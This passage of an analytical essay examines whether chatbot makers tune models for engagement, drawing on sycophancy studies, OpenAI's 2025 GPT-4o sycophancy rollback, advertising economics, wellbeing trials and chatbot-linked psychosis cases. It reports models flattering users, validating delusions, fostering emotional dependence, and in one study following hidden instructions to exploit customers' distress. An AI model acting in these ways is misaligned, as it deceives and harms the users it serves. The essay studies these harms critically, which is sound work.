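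In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference training makes models sycophantic. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies that the developers had released from each stage of training. Once a model had learned to imitate example answers, its sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

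This does not fully rule out preference training as a cause. In the data for all three models, preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Larger commercial models had also written many of the example answers, and those models had gone through preference training of their own, so approval may have shaped the examples indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they could not test the largest commercial models. They also did not study rewards from a live product's users, so their results do not contradict Meta's or those of the simulated therapy study. Still, a chatbot that flatters its users may simply have imitated flattering text, so its behaviour alone can't show that its maker tuned it for engagement.

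It is also unclear how far the 2024 simulation applies to current models. The closest recent test concerns instructions rather than training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer the customer toward an option the model would not normally recommend. Fourteen followed the instruction, and twelve used the customer's distress or money troubles as a reason to comply. Among the nine open models, exploitative replies were 10.4 percentage points more common when the customer said money was tight than when the customer said it was no issue. They were slightly less common when the customer admitted to knowing little about the subject.

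GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, pushed the hidden goal in no more than 2.1% of its replies, whereas the three Gemini models followed a plain instruction in 86.5% to 91.4%. Most current models can therefore recognise a vulnerable person and use the vulnerability when they have a goal that calls for it. GPT-6.1-sol's low rate suggests that resistance is possible, but the test did not measure whether that resistance would last through several rounds of training on user approval.

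### What an extra message is worth

Purdue earned money on every additional tablet, whereas a chatbot company may lose money on an additional message because each reply uses computing power. How closely the company's incentives resemble Purdue's depends on who pays and for what.

Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent (an invented figure, since the true cost varies with the model and the length of the reply). The company keeps $17 from a subscriber who sends 300 messages and $5 from one who sends 1,500, and it loses money on anyone who sends more than 2,000. It earns the most from subscribers who keep paying but rarely use the chatbot, although people who never use it eventually cancel. A flat subscription therefore gives the company a strong reason to want users back next month but little reason to prolong a conversation.

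Free users bring in no direct revenue without advertising. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that a leaked sales document from March 2026 offered ads in ChatGPT for as little as $15 per thousand views, or 1.5 cents a view, down from 6 cents at launch. If one message in three carried an ad, the average message would earn half a cent at the lower price and two cents at the higher. If computing cost one cent per message, each extra message would lose money at the lower price and make money at the higher. Advertising can therefore make heavier use profitable, and this becomes more likely as computing gets cheaper.

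Advertisers can also pay by the click, according to OpenAI's help page on ads. Someone choosing a laptop is probably more likely to click on an ad than someone confiding in a chatbot. Payment by the click therefore rewards conversations about buying things more than long conversations, which is a different danger from the one in premise 5.

| Source of revenue | Effect of one more message | Effect of one more month as a user |
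|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Adds a cost | Adds a payment |
| Free use without ads | Adds a cost | May lead to a subscription |
| Free use with ads | Adds a cost and perhaps ad revenue | Adds chances to show ads |
| Charge per use, paid by business customers | Adds revenue | Adds revenue |

Every entry in the last column is positive, and Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the overall metric that commercial companies often try to optimize. Investors have reason to care about retention under any of these models, because a growing base of loyal users may bring in revenue later even when the company loses money on its current users. Companion apps often combine several sources of revenue. Most of the six apps in the goodbye study sold premium features, and PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also carried ads.

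OpenAI's advertising reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. When OpenAI began testing the ads, it said free users could turn them off if they accepted a smaller daily allowance, so in effect the company offers more use in exchange for looking at ads.

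### What companies say about time spent

In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" and said they "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company (quoted in Tubefilter, 2026). When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026, its published principles included "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and it said it put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Before it had ads, OpenAI had similarly said that people should use ChatGPT when it helps and not when it doesn't, in a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*.

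A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called this promise harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about its ads, and compared the company with Meta, which gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and developers' usage fees, so the pressure on it is weaker, at least for now.

The promise is also narrower than it sounds, because a company could ignore time spent and still select its models on return rate, daily users or thumbs up. Chai's thirty-day test raised retention by a quarter while conversations grew by less than 4%. Selecting models this way need not be dishonest, since people often return to a product because it is good, but it means that a flat or falling average session length would not show that OpenAI had stopped optimizing for engagement. Longer sessions would not prove that it had broken its promise either,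 because people may have found more uses for ChatGPT.

Premise 4 needs separate evidence for each company. Chai states its aims openly in its papers, but these date from 2023 and 2024. Meta's paper shows that it tested an approval reward on real users in 2025, but not what the company trains on now. Neither these experiments nor OpenAI's promise is evidence about Anthropic, Google or xAI.

The best evidence of whether a company keeps such a promise would be its record of release decisions. In some A/B tests, people will use one version more but experts will judge it worse, and the company will have to choose between them. If OpenAI could show that it had repeatedly released the less-used version in such cases, its promise would deserve a good deal of trust. It would also be useful to know the weights in its training rewards and the targets that determine its product managers' bonuses, since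 a reward for user approval or a growth target could make engagement a goal again without anyone mentioning time spent.

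## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it flattered people. Users in an A/B test before the release had liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's main account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. The last column of the table separates the company's statements from reporting and from plaintiffs' claims.

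| Date | Event | Who supplied the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2025 | OpenAI releases a version of GPT-4o labelled GG | Reporting |
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases the next version, labelled HH | Company (the label comes from reporting) |
| 27 April 2025 | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to limit the damage | Company |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts restoring the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours | Company |
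| August 2025 | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brings GPT-4o back for paying users | Company and reporting |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April, sue OpenAI for wrongful death | Plaintiffs, through reporting |
| October 2025 | The head of ChatGPT declares a "Code Orange" over competition | Reporting |
| November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1, which includes a more conversational model | Company |
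| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT again | Company |

### What the update changed

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users.

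OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The two-term reward in the previous section would predict this. When a user mockingly asked HH whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter diagnosis from inside OpenAI, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, writing that each change "may have played a part" and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed. Even so, the company's account is stronger evidence than the simulations are that a user-feedback reward can push a real product toward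 sycophancy, because OpenAI had good reason to prefer another explanation.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI checked new models by running them on fixed sets of test questions, having experienced staff talk to them, running safety tests, and giving them to a small number of users in an A/B test. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction to avoid it. Anthropic, a rival, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

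The update did well on both the test questions and the A/B test. OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, according to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had introduced usage tracking in early 2023 over the objections of colleagues who did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025 the daily and weekly return rates had become important measures for his team.

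The staff who talked to the model were less happy with it. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

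OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the model because users had responded well, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had some justification for the decision at the time. A few experts' dislike of a model's manner is weak evidence, and a company that let them overrule thousands of users would sometimes ship a worse product. But the A/B result was not really evidence against the testers' concern, because if HH was flattering people, one would expect them to like it and come back. To settle the disagreement, OpenAI needed a measure that could distinguish users who liked HH for its help from those who liked it for its praise.

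The company's account and the reporting differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The reporting describes a Slack channel about sycophancy, which sounds like an explicit flag. The two accounts could both be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports, but then those reports left out what the responsible team knew. The channel's messages and their dates would show whether this happened. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters gave the size of the A/B gain, which would also help in judging the decision.

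### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI finished releasing HH on a Friday and was rolling it back by Sunday night, after immediate complaints from its most vocal users. The company restored GG, which it described as having "more balanced" behaviour. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. They also report that OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

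This makes the rollback less reassuring. Public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a version so flattering that ordinary users found it ridiculous, but a milder version stayed in use for months. There were earlier signs in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked his lieutenants to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

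The milder versions also matter for the lawsuits. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, but HH was the default for only a few days. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH came out. Claims like his parents' therefore concern GPT-4o and its safeguards over a longer period, and the history of HH alone can't show what caused his death.

### The two explanations

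OpenAI first explained what had happened on 29 April, in a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Simon Willison, a software developer, called the post "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's longer post of 2 May to a good engineering report on a service outage.

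The proposed switch to long-term satisfaction would help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction well. An obvious proxy is how often users return, but according to the employees, HH did better on daily returns. OpenAI made a stronger commitment in its May post, promising to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to announce subtle updates, having released this one without much explanation.

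Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he also asked what such tests would have shown. OpenAI would still have had to weigh a bad score against good usage numbers, as it did with the testers' opinions.

### GPT-5 and the pressure for a warmer chatbot

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first real test of the new approach. OpenAI scored sample answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training to reward flattering answers less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. Early A/B tests with real users are more convincing, because a score that a company trains on can improve without the behaviour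 improving as much. In those tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI gave no scores for HH or for GG, the version that replaced it, so outsiders can't tell how much worse HH was.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and many were angry that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. The company restored the model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion, the Free Press Journal reported. People who post about losing a chatbot are not typical users, but their posts show that some people wanted GPT-4o for its personality.

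Four employees said that Turley declared the "Code Orange" in October. He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. That month Altman wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let users choose a friendlier personality. A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the attention to return rates by saying that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. Usefulness does explain much of its use, but the employees' account of HH suggests that people also come back for flattery.

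GPT-5.1 followed in November. Its safety review included two kinds of test OpenAI had introduced in October, one for conversations with people showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and one for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. The table gives the share of acceptable replies, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

| Chat model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
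|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 88.3% | 94.5% |

OpenAI called the November scores slightly worse than October's. The failure rate doubled on mental health and roughly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. These tests use unusually hard conversations built around earlier models' mistakes, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use, and the August scores are low partly because of how the tests were built. Early measurements on real users pointed to slightly better performance on mental health and worse performance on emotional reliance, both with low confidence.

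OpenAI released the model anyway. It was more conversational, and OpenAI (2026) later wrote that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1. This looks like a milder version of the April choice, with user preference on one side and a safety measure on the other. This time, the company had the safety measure and published it. But it did not say what score would have stopped the release, so it is hard to judge whether its promise to block models for bad behaviour had any force.

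### The second withdrawal and the current tests

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final withdrawal from ChatGPT in January 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of daily users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates demand because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. TechRadar reported that a petition to keep the model had nearly 21,000 signatures (*'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o*, 2026). The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained of broken promises about how long the model would last (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users were making their own substitutes (*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

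OpenAI's release tests have become more demanding since then. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who adapt to the model's replies during long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI checks every reply in these conversations, whereas its standard tests check only the last. It also has the new model write the final reply in real conversations with users' identities removed, and estimates how often that reply would break OpenAI's content rules. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported that declines in performance on emotional reliance were not statistically significant and that live experiments showed no increase in bad replies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports improvements over the previous model in all three areas.

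These tests would probably catch a chatbot that encouraged a delusion or told a lonely user to rely on it alone. They are less suited to cases like the soggy cereal café, where a model praises a hopeless business plan. The user can lose her savings without becoming emotionally dependent on the model. OpenAI published a separate sycophancy score for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.1, the model it had made warmer. It may have run the test without publishing the result, since it had promised in May 2025 to run such tests.

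### Comparison with the opioid companies

Purdue and OpenAI were most alike in how they treated warnings they couldn't put into numbers. When a Purdue sales representative asked to stop visiting a New York doctor in 2014, a colleague objected that the evidence was only hearsay, and the visits continued. OpenAI set aside its testers' view as subjective. Both companies had precise measures of use but only personal impressions as evidence of a problem, so they relied on the measures. OpenAI's decision is easier to excuse, because its testers were worried about a chatbot's manner, while Purdue's staff were discussing a possible crime.

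Both companies could also have built a measure of harm earlier. Purdue had prescription data on individual doctors for years before it searched the data for signs of abuse. OpenAI had users' conversations and a written rule against sycophancy, but no release test for it. Some OpenAI staff understood the general danger well before 2025. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, found in tests around 2020 that its technology sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicide, and she said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Purdue admitted deceiving doctors about addiction, but nothing in the published record of the April update suggests that OpenAI intended harm or lied to users about a known risk.

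The companies differed most in speed. OpenAI reversed the update within days, while Purdue kept visiting more than 100 suspect prescribers over about ten years. The technology partly explains the difference. Any ChatGPT user could see the flattery and post a screenshot of it, and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone at once. A patient could not know that her doctor was among the heaviest prescribers in the country, and Purdue could not recall a tablet already swallowed. But OpenAI's speed depended on the problem being obvious, and the company took much longer to deal with GG.

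OpenAI also explained its mistake within a week, without a court order, whereas most of what is known about Purdue's decisions came out through prosecutions and lawsuits. But OpenAI chose what to include. It published no A/B figures and did not mention the return rate or the Slack channel, which became public only when employees talked to reporters seven months later. The employees' recollections are good evidence that the warning existed, but they are weaker than the dated emails and call notes in the opioid files, which show who read a warning and what they decided.

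Finally, Purdue and OpenAI both faced pressure to undo a precaution that reduced use. Purdue staff cited a doctor's falling opioid prescriptions as a reason to resume sales visits, and OpenAI's Code Orange followed complaints that the safer chatbot was too cold. A fall in use can mean that a precaution is working or that the product has got worse. After Purdue introduced a crush-resistant tablet in 2010, its data showed a sharp fall in prescriptions from its most suspect doctors, which helped to distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI could make a similar comparison by checking whether use of GPT-5 fell mainly among people whose earlier conversations showed distress or dependence, or equally among people who wanted help with practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

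## Telling harmful chatbot use from heavy use

OpenAI's April 2025 update suggests that rewarding approval can make a chatbot flatter people, but it doesn't show how many of those people were worse off. Premise 5 is that engagement tuning increases harmful use. Testing it requires evidence that the tuning harms real users, and a way to recognise harmful use, which neither session length nor return rate provides.

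### Heavy, compulsive, dependent and harmful use

Chatbot use can be heavy, compulsive, dependent or harmful. Use is compulsive when a person keeps going despite wanting to stop or cut down, and dependent when the person would feel or function worse without it. A company can see heavy use in its server logs, but it usually has to ask users about compulsion and dependence. It can establish harm only by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that use.

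These invented cases show how the four come apart.

| User | Heavy | Compulsive | Dependent | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A housebound widower who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day and feels better for it | Yes | No | Probably | Depends on the alternative |
| A programmer who works with a model all day | Yes | No | Yes, for work | Probably not |
| A woman who asks twice whether her neighbours are spying on her, and hears that they are | No | No | No | Yes |
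| A student who chats until 3 a.m. and keeps failing to cut down | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Probably |

The widower is the hardest case. He is better off talking to the chatbot than to no one, but a chatbot that encouraged him to ring his sister might do him more good. The same conversations can therefore be a benefit compared with no chatbot and a harm compared with a better one. The second comparison matters more for judging a company's design choices, because the company controls the design.

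The programmer would struggle without the model, just as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, make a similar point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. These people have lost a skill, but they can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

Pain medicine relies on the same distinctions. A patient who takes oxycodone every day for months becomes physically dependent and will suffer withdrawal if she stops suddenly. She is addicted only if she keeps taking it compulsively despite the harm. For some patients, a high, steady dose is proper treatment. American policy has not always reflected this. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised family doctors to avoid raising doses to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day without careful justification.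 Some doctors and insurers treated the figure as a ceiling and cut the doses of patients who had taken more for years.

In 2019 the FDA warned of reports that sudden cuts in opioid doses had led to severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, distress and suicide. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli et al., 2021) studied 113,618 patients on stable, higher doses. After doctors began reducing doses, overdoses were 68% more common than without a reduction, and mental health crises were more than twice as common. Some of these patients may already have been in trouble, which could be why their doctors cut the dose. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat heavy use as proof of harm. A daily time limit on chatbots would cut off the widower and the programmer without helping the woman who thinks her neighbours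 are spying on her.

### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest early trial of how chatbot use affects people emotionally, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use. The problematic use scale covers excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences, so it mixes compulsion with harm.

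People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores, but they did not randomise how long people talked. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may feel lonelier and therefore talk to the chatbot more, which is reverse causation or something close to it. His score from the first week would not reveal this. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so the analysis misses any change before then.

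The researchers did randomise the voice. The table gives the differences from text when they compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot.

| Version | Minutes a day | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The engaging voice held people's attention 42% longer than text, yet its users reported slightly less loneliness and dependence after adjusting for time spent. This is some evidence against a simple version of premise 5. But the voice itself caused people to talk longer, so the adjustment removes any harm that came through the extra time. A company deciding whether to release the voice would need to know its total effect, including the effect of longer conversations.

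Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more. Their results are a reason for caution, because heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Practical use does not seem reliably safer either. Among people who talked longer, impersonal topics were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

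Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the reason. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk for hours. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, add that 2,539 people had enrolled, so more than 60% did not finish. If people who disliked the chatbot or became distressed were likelier to leave, the final scores would look too good.

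### What averages over users hide

Phang and her or his colleagues also looked at ordinary ChatGPT users, running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations.

Phang and colleagues used classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, affection for the chatbot or use of pet names. In this analysis, they compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

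Even among some 6,000 power users, most classifiers detected the signs in fewer than 1% of a typical user's conversations. The signs appeared regularly among the most emotional tenth of these users, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. Over time, most power users showed no change or became less emotional, while a small group became more so. An average over all users would hide that group, much as an average over all doctors would have hidden Purdue's "Super Core" prescribers.

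The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in people's lives explained the increases. They also collected 4,076 survey replies, but only from people who chose to answer a pop-up. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot may not notice it or report it in a survey, and someone in a low mood may answer every question gloomily, which makes the answers look related. Comparing survey answers with conversations helps a little, and people who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs in their chats.

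### Experiments on flattery and judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomised the chatbot's behaviour. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than human advisers did.

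The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit community had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, and telling people that the reply came from an AI did not reduce them.

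In the live chats, people also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better and more trustworthy, and they were 13% more inclined to return to it for similar questions. This is the most direct human evidence for premise 5, because the same change to the chatbot worsened people's judgement and made them more inclined to come back. If people act on those intentions, a company that selected models by return rate would tend to choose the one that gives worse advice.

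The size of the harm is less certain. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may exist because the critical chatbot made people more apologetic than usual. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who was in the right is harmed little by being told so. The researchers measured intentions right after a single conversation, so it is unknown whether friendships suffered a month later, though some of the harm would fall on the friend who never got an apology.

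### Trials that found benefits

A chatbot that challenges a false belief can leave people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model prompted to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. A model's ability to persuade can therefore help or harm, depending on what its designers instruct it to do.

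*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Over four weeks, users improved more than people on a waiting list, and symptoms fell by about half among those with depression. The trial compared Therabot with no treatment rather than with a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations, unlike in most ChatGPT use. But it suggests that long conversations with a well-designed chatbot can help people who are struggling, so the widower's case is more than hypothetical.

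The evidence on companionship is more mixed. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) describes a review in *JMIR Mental Health* that found possible short-term relief from loneliness alongside reports of addiction-like attachment, harmful advice and self-harm. Both could be true, because a product can help many people slightly while seriously harming a few. A trial of 200 people would usually detect the small benefit but miss the rare harm.

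### How often conversations go wrong

Company data can show rare events that trials miss. Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

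The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance or divine. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. By this measure, the programmer is in one of the safest groups despite long hours of use.

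Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written, which some users came to see as inauthentic. The researchers found signs of distorted beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. These rates are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

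The finding most relevant to engagement tuning is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got more thumbs up than the rest. Only some users leave ratings, so this may not hold for everyone. But it fits the experiments by Cheng's team, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in finding the opposite. The share of risky conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the people leaving feedback had changed.

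OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for users rather than conversations.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

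The last column is based on Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The numbers are large, but they include everyone who showed signs of trouble while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Suicidal thinking would also be common among callers to a helpline, even if the helpline did not cause it.

### Base rates and false alarms

Whether a rate is high depends on what it would be without chatbots. Platformer cites survey figures showing that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% isn't directly comparable, because it covers all ages and counts only what people typed. But with distress this common, any product with 800 million users will have many users in distress.

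Age makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot caused a user's psychosis. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* reports that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and that psychosis most often begins at these ages. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 young adults develop psychosis each year. Among 10 million who use chatbots, 2,500 would develop it that year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have chat logs full of their delusions.

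Detecting rare events also produces false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. If 700 of a million users showed real signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would find 630 real cases and 999 false ones. Unless the company corrected for these errors, it would report a rate of 0.16% instead of 0.07%. Human review helps but does not remove the uncertainty, because reviewers also disagree. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

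### Patients whose delusions involved a chatbot

Hospital records provide evidence from outside the companies. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, reviewed records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that the team found such links in a small fraction of mental health patients, and that 61% of the cases involved a first episode of psychosis. First-episode patients may be unusually vulnerable, or they may simply be younger and use chatbots more.

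Researchers in Denmark searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and identified 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. The search probably missed cases, since a doctor who doesn't ask about chatbots won't write about them. The 38 may also include patients who would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

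In individual cases, the chatbot's effect is hard to separate from other causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose doctors had already diagnosed psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have made treatment harder. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man whose mania came from drugs, but whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* covers a woman who had no history of psychosis, but who took prescription stimulants and had been awake for 36 hours.

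*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur after a week of total insomnia and cold symptoms. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Here the messages came before the crisis, which makes the chatbot a more plausible contributor, but an infection and a week without sleep could also explain much of her condition.

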